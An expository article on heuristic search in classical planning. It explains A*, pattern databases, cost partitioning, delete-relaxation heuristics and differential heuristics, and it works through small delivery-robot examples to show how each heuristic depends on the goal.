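# Goal-specific heuristics in classical planning and learned heuristics that generalize across goals

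## Planning tasks, A* search and heuristic functions

Classical planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions from a known starting situation to a goal when every action has exactly one outcome. Examples include delivery problems, sliding-tile puzzles and the Rubik's Cube. Most modern planners use search. They simulate actions in a model of the problem and continue from the most promising of the resulting situations. They usually rank these situations with a heuristic function, which estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal. These search procedures work with any goal, but many of the heuristics that make them fast rely on values computed for one goal, which must be recomputed when the goal changes.

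### Domains, instances and plans

Much of the vocabulary of planning comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a program for a robot that moves between places and pushes boxes. *STRIPS* describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the robot can act, and its effects. It splits the effects into an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that stop being true. Anything on neither list stays as it was, so the program does not have to prove after every step that the boxes the robot did not touch are still where they were.

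Planners today separate a problem's general rules from its particulars. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A planning domain defines the relations that describe situations (such as "x is in y") and the action schemas, which are actions with placeholders for objects. An instance supplies the objects, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts true at a given moment, and a goal is a condition, normally a set of facts that must hold. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal.

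For example, suppose a small delivery domain has four rooms, A, B, C and D, in a line, with one robot and one package. The robot can move to an adjacent room, pick up the package if they are in the same room, and put the package down in the robot's current room. Each action costs 1. Picking up the package in B has the preconditions "robot in B" and "package in B"; it adds "robot holds package" and deletes "package in B". The robot has 4 possible positions and the package has 5 (any of the rooms, or the robot's grip), so there are 4 × 5 = 20 states.

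Suppose the robot starts in A, the package lies in B, and the goal is "package in D". The shortest plan has five actions: move to B, pick up, move to C, move to D, put down. The goal does not specify the robot's location, so four of the 20 states satisfy it, one for each room the robot might be in. Adding "robot in A" to the goal would leave only one.

### How A* works

With 20 states, a program could list them all. Realistic instances have far too many, so a planner generates states as it searches, and the order in which it generates them determines how much work it has to do. The best-known rule for choosing that order is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced for finding minimum-cost paths through a graph. In planning, the graph's nodes are states and its arcs are actions.

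A* gives each state s that it reaches a score,

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to s, and h(s) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from s to the goal. The score therefore estimates the cost of a whole plan that passes through s. The algorithm keeps a queue of states waiting for attention and repeats a short loop:

1. Put the initial state in the queue.
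2. Take out the state with the lowest f, preferring a goal state if there is a tie.
3. If that state satisfies the goal, stop and read the plan off by tracing back to the start.
4. Otherwise expand it: apply every applicable action, score the resulting states, and put in the queue any that are new or that the search has now reached more cheaply than before. Return to step 2.

A* checks whether a state satisfies the goal when it removes the state from the queue, not when it first adds it, because the first path it finds to a goal state may not be optimal.

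For the delivery instance, one simple heuristic counts the moves between the package's current room and D, ignoring the pick-up, the put-down and the robot's walk to the package. A* then runs as follows.

| Step | State taken from the queue | g | h | f | States added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot A, package B | 0 | 2 | 2 | robot B, package B |
| 2 | robot B, package B | 1 | 2 | 3 | robot C, package B; robot B, package held |
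| 3 | robot B, package held | 2 | 2 | 4 | robot A, package held; robot C, package held |
| 4 | robot C, package B | 2 | 2 | 4 | robot D, package B |
| 5 | robot C, package held | 3 | 1 | 4 | robot C, package C; robot D, package held |
| 6 | robot D, package held | 4 | 0 | 4 | robot D, package D |
| 7 | robot D, package D | 5 | 0 | 5 | none: the goal test succeeds |

The search expands six states. One of these expansions, in step 4, is wasted because the robot has walked past the package without picking it up. Ten of the 20 states never enter the queue.

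Planning research often uses two algorithms related to A*. Weighted A* uses f(s) = g(s) + w·h(s) with w > 1, which usually reaches a goal sooner but yields higher-cost plans. Greedy best-first search ignores g(s) and uses f(s) = h(s).

### What a good estimate buys

The perfect heuristic, h*(s), is the lowest cost of any path from s to the goal. A planner that had h* would hardly need to search, because it could always step to a neighbour on a lowest-cost path. The Linköping University course *Automated Planning* argues that computing h* must therefore be hard, since finding optimal plans is provably hard in general and h* would make it easy. Planners use approximations of h* instead.

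A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates, so that h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state s. Hart and colleagues proved that A* with an admissible heuristic always returns a lowest-cost plan. Until the search ends, the queue always holds some state that lies on a lowest-cost path and already has the correct g. Since h does not overestimate, the f of that state is at most the cost of the optimal plan. A goal state reached by a higher-cost path has a higher f, so A* cannot remove it from the queue first. Weighted A* has a weaker guarantee. Bonet and Geffner (2001) note in *Planning as heuristic search* that, with an admissible heuristic, it returns a plan that costs at most w times the optimum.

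An admissible heuristic does not necessarily make A* fast. The estimate h(s) = 0 is admissible for every problem but gives the search no guidance. Admissible estimates are more useful when they are high. *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\** (Dechter and Pearl, 1985) shows that with an admissible h, A* eventually expands every state in its queue whose f is below the cost of the cheapest plan, and never expands one whose f is above it. Raising the estimate of a state that lies off the cheapest paths can therefore raise its f above that cost, so that A* never expands it. In the delivery instance, A* expands 10 states with h = 0, 6 with the package-distance heuristic and 5 with h*, which is the minimum here because each of the plan's five actions requires one expansion.

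The connection between a heuristic's accuracy and the number of states A* expands is looser than those figures suggest. In *Common Misconceptions Concerning Heuristic Search*, Holte (2010) constructs a case in which a more accurate admissible heuristic makes A* expand arbitrarily many more states. The extra states have an f-value equal to the optimal cost, and A* may or may not expand such states depending on how it breaks ties. A low estimate along the cheapest path can bring the goal into the queue early, so that A* avoids expanding them.

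In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2007) examined how many states A* must expand when its heuristic is the perfect one minus a small constant. One of their test domains was Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, there are 10,092,544 reachable states. A* must expand 5,046,269 of them if the constant is 1, and 10,092,510, nearly all, if it is 3. The robot can take the balls in many different orders, so about half of all states lie on some optimal plan, and a slightly imperfect heuristic cannot rule them out. Helmert and Röger conclude that, past a certain point, refining the heuristic is not the way to make optimal planning faster. Planners that accept non-optimal plans solve the same Gripper tasks in milliseconds, so the result is more about the difficulty of optimal planning than about heuristics in general.

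### Where the goal enters

The goal, room D, enters the loop above only through the test in step 3 and through h. The actions come from the domain, g adds up the costs of the actions taken so far, and the queue sorts numbers. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, observe that the heuristic affects A* only when the next state is selected from the queue. Hart and colleagues made the same point in 1968 when they described A* as a family of algorithms from which the choice of h selects a member.

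When the goal changes, the loop stays the same and the goal test needs only the new condition, but the old values of h can mislead the search. If the robot still starts in A and the package in B, but the goal becomes "package in A", the optimal plan has four actions: move to B, pick up, move back to A, put down. A* expands 4 states with perfect values for the new goal and 7 with h = 0. If the programmer updates the goal test but keeps the perfect values for "package in D", A* expands 12. The first six expansions take the package to D, where the goal test fails, and A* then expands six more states before it removes a goal state from the queue.

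The outdated heuristic is therefore worse than no heuristic, even though it was perfect for its original goal. It is also no longer admissible, because its values overestimate the distance to the new goal in several states. A* still returns the four-action plan in this instance, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

The goal also affects which heuristic a person or program should choose to build. Tracking the package and ignoring the robot is a sensible simplification when the goal is about the package. If the goal becomes "robot in D", the same simplification is useless. Recomputing the heuristic for the new goal gives zero in every state, because a problem that ignores the robot has nothing left to achieve. The designer has to track something else. The same choice arises for pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances in a simplified copy of the problem.

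The usual notation, h(s), shows only the state, although the estimate also depends on the goal. Hart and colleagues began with the true cost h(n, t) of getting from node n to node t, then defined h(n) as its minimum over the goal nodes. For most of their analysis, Futuhi and Sturtevant explicitly assume that every instance shares one goal, and they treat goal-dependent heuristics separately.

A goal-specific heuristic is a function h(s) whose stored values or weights are valid for one goal. A goal-conditioned heuristic is a function h(s,g) that takes the goal as an input. Straight-line distance on a road map is goal-conditioned, since the formula takes the coordinates of two cities and any city can be the destination. In the delivery domain, a table for h(s) has 20 entries, while a table for h(s,g), with any single state allowed as the goal, has 400. For Gripper with 16 balls, the h(s,g)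 table would need about a hundred trillion entries, so a usable h(s,g) has to be a compact formula or a trained network that exploits regularities in the problem.

Another long-standing way to handle new goals is to build the heuristic automatically. A heuristic generator takes the description of an instance, including its goal, and produces a heuristic for it. Bonet and Geffner's planner HSP2 does this by estimating the cost of reaching the goal's facts from the facts of the current state. A new goal needs no new programming, but the planner has to calculate the estimate from scratch in every new state it generates.

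### Three kinds of generalization

A heuristic learned from examples is useful only if it gives good estimates for cases outside those examples. Aichmüller and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalization, each broader than the one before.

The narrowest form of generalization is to new states. In the delivery domain, a network might train on 12 of the 20 states with the goal "package in D" and then have to estimate heuristic values for the other eight. The network doesn't need the goal as an input, because the goal never changes.

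The next step is generalization to both new states and new goals. The rooms and the package stay the same, but the network trains on deliveries to B, C and D and is then tested on deliveries to A, so it needs the goal as an input. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, made the same change. A conventional value function V(s) estimates the future reward from a state s. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) added the goal g as a second input, trained the resulting function V(s,g) on many goals, and showed that it could generalize to goals that were not in its training data.

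The widest kind of generalization adds problem size. For example, a heuristic trained on four rooms and one package might have to handle nine rooms and six packages. A table fails here, and so does any network with a fixed number of inputs, because the larger problem has more facts than the network has inputs. The demand is still reasonable because the domain is separate from the instance. The larger problem uses the same relations and action schemas, so a rule such as "fetch the package, then carry it towards its destination" still applies. Aichmüller and colleagues pursue this kind of generalization with a network that accepts any number of objects.

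A heuristic's success at the narrowest kind of generalization is not evidence that it will succeed at the wider kinds. A network that has learned the distance to D from every state may have learned nothing useful for estimating the distance to A. If a test changes the starting states, the goals and the number of objects all at once, a good score on larger instances does not show how well the heuristic handles new goals.

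When only the goal of a planning problem changes, which parts of a planner can stay as they are, and which need rebuilding? How much of that rebuilding can a learned heuristic avoid by staying accurate for goals and problem sizes it wasn't trained on?

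## Pattern databases: a table computed for one goal

A pattern database is a table of distances computed in a simplified copy of a problem that keeps only a few of its variables, called the pattern. Culberson and Schaeffer introduced the idea in 1996 and set it out in full in *Pattern Databases* (1998). Some of the strongest admissible heuristics in planning still use it. Every distance in the table is to one goal, so when the goal changes, the planner has to recompute the table and sometimes choose different variables.

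### Building the table

A variable is a feature of the state that has exactly one value at a time. The delivery domain has two variables, the robot's position (A, B, C or D) and the package's position (A, B, C, D or held). For the goal "package in D", a planner can build a table in five steps using only the package variable.

1. Choose the pattern, in this case the package's position.
2. Project the problem onto the pattern by deleting every mention of other variables from the actions, the initial state and the goal. "Pick up the package in B" loses its precondition "robot in B", so it now applies whenever the package is in B. Moving the robot no longer changes anything. The 20 states collapse into five abstract states, one for each position of the package.
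3. List the abstract states that satisfy the goal. Only "package in D" does.
4. Search backward from those states, nearest first, and record the distance of each state the search reaches. One put-down leads from "held" to D, so "held" gets 1. One pick-up leads from A, B or C to "held", so these three get 2.
5. Keep the distances in memory. During the real search, A* reads off the package's position in each new state and looks up the entry for it.

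A single backward sweep finds the goal distances of all the abstract states, whereas a forward search would have to run separately from each one. The sweep is easy to program for a sliding-tile puzzle because every move can be undone. Planning actions can be harder to reverse because an action may lead to the same state from several others. For example, an action that sends the robot to A from any of four rooms has four possible predecessor states. Sievers, Ortlieb and Helmert (2012), in *Efficient Implementation of Pattern Database Heuristics for Classical Planning*, replace such an action with several copies, one for each possible previous value of the variable. They also number the table entries to make lookups fast. If the robot's rooms are numbered 0 to 3 and the package's positions 0 to 4, the entry for a state in a two-variable table is number robot + 4 × package.

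The sweep also needs a finite list of goal states to start from. A goal such as "at least 10 litres of fuel" holds for infinitely many fuel levels, which is one reason pattern databases were adopted late in planning with numeric variables. Gnad, Alon and colleagues (*PDBs Go Numeric*, 2025) made them work there by limiting the number of abstract states. Fritzsche, Gnad and colleagues (*Managing Infinite Abstractions in Numeric Pattern Database Heuristics*, 2026) found cases where computing only a finite part of the simplified problem necessarily gives an uninformative heuristic, and proposed improvements.

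*Abstraction Heuristics for Planning* (Haslum and Helmert, 2008) gives a short proof that pattern databases are admissible. Deleting variables removes conditions and never adds any, so every plan for the real problem also works in the simplified copy, at no greater cost. The lowest-cost path in the copy therefore costs at most as much as the lowest-cost real plan.

The table's estimate may be much lower than the length of the real plan. With the robot in A and the package in B, the table gives 2 because the copy leaves out all the walking, but the real plan takes five actions. A* with this table expands seven or eight states here, depending on how it breaks ties, compared with ten for h = 0 and five for the perfect heuristic. A pattern containing both variables would give the perfect heuristic, but its table would have 20 entries, one for every state of the original problem.

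### Combining several tables

The size of a table is the product of the number of values each of its variables can take, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Planners therefore build several small tables and combine their estimates. If each estimate is a lower bound on the true cost, the maximum is too. The sum is usually higher and so more useful, but it can count the same action twice. *Planning with Pattern Databases* (Edelkamp, 2001) gives a minimal example in which one action makes two goal facts true at once. A table for each fact gives an estimate of 1, so the sum is 2, although the plan has only one action.

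The estimates from two tables can safely be added when no action changes a variable in both patterns. Each action in a real plan then counts toward at most one table's estimate, so the sum cannot exceed the plan's cost. Haslum, Botea and colleagues note in *Domain-Independent Construction of Pattern Database Heuristics for Cost-Optimal Planning* (2007) that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and easy to check.

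Suppose the delivery domain has a second package and the robot can carry both at once. The robot starts in A, both packages lie in B, and both must go to D. The shortest plan has seven actions: three moves, two pick-ups and two put-downs.

| Patterns | May a planner add them? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| {package 1} and {package 2} | yes | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| {robot, package 1} and {robot, package 2} | no, because a move changes the robot's position in both | maximum of 5 and 5 = 5 (the sum, 10, is too high) |
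| {robot, package 1} and {package 2} | yes | 5 + 2 = 7 |

The last pair gives the exact cost, although neither table covers the whole problem. For larger collections, Haslum and colleagues use what they call the canonical heuristic, which adds up the table values in each maximal set of patterns whose values a planner may add, then takes the largest sum.

Tables that share an action can also be added if the action's cost is divided between them. If a move costs ½ instead of 1 in each of the two tables that include the robot, each table gives 3½ for the starting state, and the sum is again 7. Haslum and Helmert state the general rule that the sum is admissible as long as an action's costs across all the tables total no more than its real cost. Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, use a greedy version called saturated cost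 partitioning, which gives one table only as much of each action's cost as its own estimates require and passes the remainder on to the next table.

When the goal changes, a planner can keep its list of the patterns it may add, because the simple condition depends only on which variables each action changes. It must recompute the saturated charges, since they depend on the distances in the tables.

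### When the goal changes

The table for the package variable looks like this under three different goals:

| Package's position | Goal: package in D | Goal: package in A | Goal: robot in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| held | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the goal changes from "package in D" to "package in A", the planner can reuse much of the construction. The variables, the projected actions and the numbering of the entries come from the domain and its objects, so they stay the same. The planner only has to mark a different abstract state as the goal and repeat the backward search. If it keeps the old table instead, a package already in A gets an estimate of 2, although the true distance to the goal is 0.

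Recomputing the table does not help for the goal "robot in A", because a copy without the robot has no goal left. The planner instead needs a table for the robot variable, with the values A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3. More generally, Haslum and colleagues state that a pattern with no goal variable is always redundant.

A smaller example shows how an out-of-date table affects the search. A robot stands in B, with no package to deliver, and A* has the exact distances to D: 3 from A, 2 from B, 1 from C and 0 from D. Someone changes the goal test to "robot in A" but leaves the distances alone. A* expands B, which adds A to the queue with f = 1 + 3 = 4 and C with f = 1 + 1 = 2. It then expands C and D, which has f = 2 + 0 = 2, before it removes A from the queue. With the right distances, or with h = 0 and ties broken in favour of the goal, it would have expanded only B. The number of unnecessary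 expansions grows with the number of rooms. On a line of 1,000 rooms, with the start in the second room, the new goal in the first and the old goal in the last, A* expands 999 rooms to find a one-move plan.

A* still finds the plan if the table's entries are all finite, because on a finite graph it eventually gets to every state in the queue. But when the backward search never reaches an abstract state, the table records its distance as infinite, and planners commonly discard such states as dead ends. A dead end for the old goal may lie on the only route to the new one, in which case a planner with the old table would wrongly conclude that there is no plan.

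A* also loses its guarantee of a shortest plan, except when exactly one state satisfies the new goal, as in the example above. Exact distances and pattern database entries are consistent, meaning that h(a) ≤ c + h(b) for any action that leads from state a to state b at cost c. Because of this, f never decreases along a path. A* therefore finds a cheapest path to each state, including the single goal state, before taking that state out of the queue, whichever goal the distances were computed for.

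If several states satisfy the new goal, A* may select a more distant one first. Suppose the robot is at B and its new goal is to reach a charging point, with one at A and another at D. A is one move away and D is two, but the old distances give A an f of 4 and D an f of 2, so A* returns the two-move plan. Several states usually satisfy a planning goal because it leaves many variables open. For example, "package in D" doesn't specify where the robot ends up.

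### From puzzles to planning

The 15-puzzle, on which Culberson and Schaeffer tested the method, has 15 numbered tiles and one empty square in a 4 × 4 frame, and about 10 trillion reachable positions. Their patterns fixed eight of the 16 components, seven tiles and the empty square, and left the other tiles blank. The number of ways to place eight distinct components on 16 squares is

16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 = 518,918,400,

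so a table with one byte per entry takes about 495 MB (counting a megabyte as 2²⁰ bytes). Each table took less than an hour to compute on a 128-processor machine.

The usual heuristic at the time was Manhattan distance, which adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its place. On a standard set of 100 starting positions, a search with Manhattan distance visited 36.3 billion nodes. With half of each of two tables in memory, the search visited 35.0 million, 1,038 times fewer. It ran only 6 to 12 times faster, depending on how many lookups the program made per position, because Manhattan distance takes so little time to compute.

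These tests used iterative-deepening A* (IDA*), which runs a series of depth-first searches with a rising limit on f and so needs very little memory. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, used the same algorithm on the cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states. One table covered the eight corner pieces (88,179,840 entries), and two more covered six edge pieces each (42,577,920 entries per table). Together they used 82 MB. Korf had to take the maximum of the three values rather than their sum, because every twist of a face moves both corner and edge pieces. The program solved ten random scrambles optimally, in 16 to 18 moves, which as far as Korf could determine nobody had done before. Korf estimated that each scramble needing 18 moves would have taken over 250 years with Manhattan distance, whereas a complete search to that depth with the tables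 would take less than four weeks.

In both puzzles, a person chose the patterns. Edelkamp brought the method to planning, where a program has only a description of the task to work from. His planner finds the variables by looking for groups of facts of which exactly one is true at any time, then groups these variables into patterns within a size limit. It solved every Logistics problem (deliveries by truck and aeroplane) from the 2000 planning competition, the largest with nearly 10⁸⁶ states, but it used weighted A*, so its plans were not guaranteed to be optimal. The search was about 100 times faster than the same search with the heuristic of FF, a leading planner at the time. It usually expanded more states, but looking up a value in a table is much faster than computing FF's heuristic, which requires solving a simplified planning problem for every state.

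Packing variables by size ignores whether they are useful together. Haslum and colleagues instead searched for useful patterns. Their program starts with one pattern for each variable in the goal. At each step, it considers ways to add one variable to one pattern, checks on a sample of states how often each addition would raise the estimate, and keeps the best one. The planner found optimal solutions to 28 of 40 puzzles from Sokoban, a box-pushing game that is hard even for specialized programs, and to 93 of 100 positions of the 15-puzzle. The goal determines where the search for patterns starts, so a new goal can lead to different patterns as well as different distances.

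### Who pays for the table

Whether a table is worth building depends on how many searches will use it. The backward search does not use the starting state, so one table works for every start with the same goal. Culberson and Schaeffer call the computation per search negligible once it is spread over all possible searches, and Korf notes that the program needs to compute the table only once for each goal state. Korf's three tables took about an hour to build, while a complete search to depth 17 took about two days, so the tables would have been worth building even for a single scramble.

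A domain-independent planner usually cannot reuse a table from an earlier task because, as Sievers and colleagues explain, each task in a planning benchmark has its own states, actions and goal. The planner must therefore save enough search time in a single run to make up for the time spent building the table. In the experiments of Haslum and colleagues, building the heuristic took 84.6% of the running time on Sokoban and 96% on the 15-puzzle, where the average run lasted 1,440 seconds and the search took only 58.

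The 15-puzzle positions all share one goal, so the planner could have reused one set of tables instead of building new ones for each position. The 93 solved positions took about 37 hours in total. By a rough estimate, reusing one set would have cut that to about two hours. The real saving would probably be somewhat smaller, because the planner tailors its patterns to states near each start.

One response is to build tables faster. Sievers and colleagues worked directly on entry numbers instead of storing the whole graph of abstract states. With a limit of 10 million entries per table, their procedure finished a table for 279 of 280 competition tasks within 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory, while a basic version finished 106. A planner using the faster procedure solved 156 of the tasks, compared with 141 for the best earlier planner of this type.

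Another response is to accept the time and memory that building the tables takes. Franco, Lelis and colleagues (2018), in *The Complementary1 Planner in the IPC 2018*, allowed their planner up to 900 seconds and 8 GB per task to generate tables. It came second in that year's optimal-planning contest, solving 124 tasks to the winner's 126. They did not enter it in the contest for plans of any quality, because there a planner can often find a plan sooner than it could build the tables.

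Phung and colleagues move part of the work of choosing patterns outside the planner's time limit. A large language model repeatedly rewrites a short Python program for one domain, guided by how well a planner performs on training tasks. The finished program reads a new task, including its goal, and returns a list of patterns almost instantly, whereas the most selective of the methods they compared it with spends up to 100 seconds per task choosing patterns. On 210 test tasks from seven domains, the evolved programs led to 61 solutions, against 75 for a method that uses all useful patterns of up to three variables. The evolved programs trailed 4 to 20 in one elevator domain but led 57 to 55 across the other six. The rule for choosing variables carries over between tasks, but the planner still computes the distances from scratch for each one.

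### Korf's conjecture

Larger tables give better estimates, and Korf proposed a simple formula for how much better. Let n be the number of states in the problem, b the number of new states each move leads to, m the number of entries in the table, and t the number of nodes the search generates. A typical start lies about log_b n moves from the goal, and a typical entry in the table is about log_b m. If the heuristic saves that many levels of search, then

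t ≈ b^(log_b n − log_b m) = n/m.

Table size multiplied by search effort should therefore be roughly constant, so doubling the memory should halve the search. For Rubik's Cube, the formula predicts 250 billion nodes per scramble. The actual average was 353 billion, 1.4 times as many. Korf acknowledged that both approximations are inaccurate and that their errors partly cancel out. The table's entries are higher on average than log_b m, but IDA* spends disproportionate time on states with low entries.

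Korf later derived a refined version, M·t = n with M = m/(1 + log m). In *Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics* (2014), Holte checked it against Korf's figures for four Rubik's Cube tables. The largest table has 35 times as many entries as the smallest, but M·t varied by only about 13%.

Holte nevertheless doubts that the number of entries is what matters in general. Some entries are useless because no real state corresponds to them. In one simplified version of Blocks World, a domain about stacking blocks, only 89,400 of 1,310,720 abstract states correspond to states the search can reach. Tables of different sizes can also hold the same information. For example, Holte describes a 21-state abstraction of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that shrinks to six states without changing any estimate. More simply, the package table above has five entries whether the goal is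 "package in D" or "robot in A", but it is worthless for the second goal.

The formula also describes a search with a single table, but splitting the same memory between two tables and taking the maximum of their values usually works much better. Haslum and Helmert add that the relationship holds on average but varies widely across abstractions and instances. The formula seems best treated as a rule of thumb for comparing similar tables for the same goal.

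Where the rule holds, it can be used to estimate how much work sharing a table saves. Suppose computing one entry takes about as much work as generating one node, and k starts share a goal. The total work is then m + k·n/m, which is lowest when m = √(kn), and the work per start is 2√(n/k). With a hundred starts per goal, each solution takes a tenth of the work it would take if every start had a different goal. For a single Rubik's Cube scramble, the best table would have about 6.6 billion entries, nearly 40 times as many as Korf's three tables combined, so in practice memory often runs out before the table reaches the best size.

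## Classical heuristics that accept any goal

A planner has to rebuild a pattern database whenever the goal changes, but other classical heuristics take the goal as an input. Some compute each estimate from the current state and the goal. Others store distances that are useful for any goal state, or use a puzzle's symmetry to turn a new goal into an old one.

The simplest estimate that works for any state and goal is the number of goal facts that are not yet true, which *STRIPS* used. Seipp points out in the course slides *Artificial Intelligence Planning* that this estimate ignores the actions. It also depends heavily on how the programmer words the task. Suppose someone adds a final action whose preconditions are the old goal and whose only effect is a new fact, "done", and then makes "done" the whole goal. Every state short of the goal then gets an estimate of 1.

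### Ignoring what actions delete

The delete relaxation is a simplified version of a planning problem in which each action keeps its preconditions and add list but loses its delete list, so facts stay true once they become true. A robot that walks from room A to room B is then in both rooms, and a package it picks up is both in its grip and on the floor.

Every real plan also works in the relaxed problem, so h⁺(s), the cost of an optimal relaxed plan from s, never exceeds the true cost. Bonet and Geffner note that computing h⁺ is NP-hard because set covering is a special case. If the actions have no preconditions and each adds several goal facts, an optimal relaxed plan is the smallest set of actions that covers the goal.

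Their planners approximate h⁺ by estimating the cost of each fact separately. Let c(p) be the estimated cost of making fact p true, starting from state s. When every action costs 1,

c(p) = 0 if p is true in s, and otherwise c(p) = min [1 + c(preconditions of a)] over the actions a that add p.

The formula needs a cost for a set of facts, since an action can have several preconditions. The heuristic h-max uses the highest cost in the set, and h-add uses the sum:

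- h-max: c(P) = max of c(p) over the facts p in P
- h-add: c(P) = sum of c(p) over the facts p in P

Either way, the estimate is h(s,g) = c(g), the cost of the set of goal facts. The program starts with a cost of 0 for the facts true in s and infinity for the rest, then applies the formula repeatedly until no cost changes. This takes time polynomial in the number of facts and actions.

In the delivery domain from earlier, suppose the robot is in D, the package is in A, and the goal is "package in D and robot in A". The real plan has 11 actions: three moves to A, a pick-up, three moves back to D, a put-down, and three more moves to A. The program works out these costs:

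| Fact | Cheapest way to make it true | Cost in h-max | Cost in h-add |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot in D | already true | 0 | 0 |
| package in A | already true | 0 | 0 |
| robot in C | move from D | 1 | 1 |
| robot in B | move from C | 2 | 2 |
| robot in A | move from B | 3 | 3 |
| package held | pick up in A | 4 | 4 |
| package in D | put down in D | 5 | 5 |
| package in C | put down in C | 5 | 6 |
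| package in B | put down in B | 5 | 7 |

Under the relaxation, reaching the two goal facts separately takes 5 and 3 actions, so h-max gives 5 and h-add gives 8. The shortest relaxed plan also has five actions. The robot walks to A and picks up the package, and because it still counts as being in D, it can put the package down there immediately. It also still counts as being in A, which satisfies the other goal fact. The relaxed plan leaves out six moves that the real plan needs, three from A to D and three back.

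The h-add estimate is closer to the true cost here only because it counts the walk to A twice, once for each goal fact. Double counting can also make the estimate exceed the true cost, so h-add is not admissible. h-max is admissible because making a set of facts true costs at least as much as making its most expensive member true.

### Extracting a relaxed plan

Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, avoid most of the double counting by building an actual relaxed plan. Their heuristic, h-FF, takes three steps in each state:

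1. Build layers of facts forward from the state. Each layer contains everything in the previous one plus whatever the applicable actions add. Stop at the first layer, number m, that contains the whole goal.
2. Work backward from layer m. If a needed fact was already in the previous layer, carry it back. Otherwise choose an action that adds it, and put that action's preconditions on the list of needed facts.
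3. Count the chosen actions. If Oᵢ is the set chosen between layers i and i + 1, then h-FF(s) = |O₀| + |O₁| + … + |Oₘ₋₁|.

Without delete lists, no action can interfere with another, so the backward pass never has to undo a choice and the whole procedure runs in polynomial time. The relaxed plan it finds is not always optimal, so h-FF is not admissible either. In the delivery example, h-FF finds the five-action relaxed plan and returns 5.

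Suppose instead that the robot is in A, two packages lie in B, and the goal is to hold both. The real plan has three actions, one move and two pick-ups. The h-add value is 4, because each package costs 2 and the sum includes the move twice. The h-FF plan includes the move once and gives the correct value, 3. The h-max value is 2.

The differences grow with the number of goal facts. In the Gripper task with 16 balls, if the robot starts in the same room as the balls, the optimal plan has 47 actions, made up of 16 pick-ups, 16 put-downs and 15 moves. In the relaxed problem, the robot needs to change rooms only once, so h⁺ and h-FF are both 33. The h-add value is 48, one more than the length of the optimal plan. The h-max value is 2 for any number of balls. Bonet and Geffner call h-max almost useless in Gripper. Their planners' running time grew exponentially with h-max, but the planners had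 no difficulty with h-add.

### A new goal with the same code

When the goal in the delivery example changes to "robot in A", the same program returns the correct value, 3, under all three heuristics. With a pattern database that tracks only the package, someone would have to choose new variables.

The fact costs in the table above do not depend on the goal. The program uses the goal only at the end, to choose which costs to combine. If the goal changes but the state stays the same, the program can therefore compute h-max and h-add from the same table by combining a different set of rows.

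A heuristic that accepts every goal can still be much more accurate for some goals than for others. Here the estimate was exact for the new goal and 6 too low for the old one. The relaxation keeps old positions true, which doesn't shorten a shortest walk because such a walk never enters a room twice. It does shorten a plan that has to return somewhere, so the estimate drops well below the true cost.

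Planning competitions test this generality because each problem has its own goal. In the first round of the 1998 contest, HSP, a planner that uses h-add, solved 82 of 140 problems, while its three rivals solved 63, 63 and 64. However, HSP often took longer or found longer plans. In the next contest, in 2000, FF beat all the other fully automatic planners.

This flexibility requires extra computation in every state. Bonet and Geffner report that HSP and its successor HSP2 spend over 80% of their running time computing the heuristic. On the 15-puzzle, the two planners generate fewer than a thousand states per second, while a specialized solver generated several hundred thousand per second on the larger 24-puzzle.

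Another of their planners, HSPr, avoids the repeated work by searching backward from the goal. It computes the fact costs once, from the initial state, and estimates the cost of any set of subgoals by adding up the costs of its facts. The resulting table works for every goal with the same initial state, whereas a pattern database works for every initial state with the same goal.

HSPr generates states six to seven times faster than the forward planners, but in many problems this does not help, and in several HSPr performs worse. Working backward can produce sets of subgoals that no real state satisfies, such as a set that requires two blocks to be directly on the same block. HSPr looks for pairs of facts that can never be true together and discards any set that contains one, but it does not find every such pair.

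*The GRT Planning System* (2001) instead computes fact costs backward from the goal and then searches forward. Its estimates are quick to look up but valid only for that goal. It also has to fill in any facts the goal leaves unspecified, because the backward computation needs a single state to start from.

### Stored distances that serve every goal state

On a road map or a game level, a program can visit every state in advance. Storing the distance between every pair of the N states would give a perfect h(s,g) for any start and goal state, but the table would need about N²/2 entries. *Memory-Based Heuristics for Explicit State Spaces* (Sturtevant, Felner and colleagues, 2009) introduced true-distance heuristics, which store exact distances for only some of the pairs.

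The simplest is the differential heuristic, which several groups found independently. The programmer chooses k states as pivots, and the program searches outward from each pivot p to record its distance d(p,s) to every state s. The estimate is

h(s,g) = max over pivots p of |d(p,s) − d(p,g)|.

If every action can be undone at the same cost, this estimate is admissible. By the triangle inequality, going from p to s directly costs no more than going by way of g, so

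d(p,s) ≤ d(p,g) + d(g,s), and hence d(p,s) − d(p,g) ≤ d(s,g).

Swapping s and g gives d(p,g) − d(p,s) ≤ d(s,g). Both differences are at most the true distance, so their absolute value is too, and so is the maximum over all pivots. If some actions work in only one direction, d(p,s) − d(p,g) bounds the cost of getting from g to s, not from s to g. Only d(p,g) − d(p,s) is then safe to use, unless the program also stores distances from each state to the pivots.

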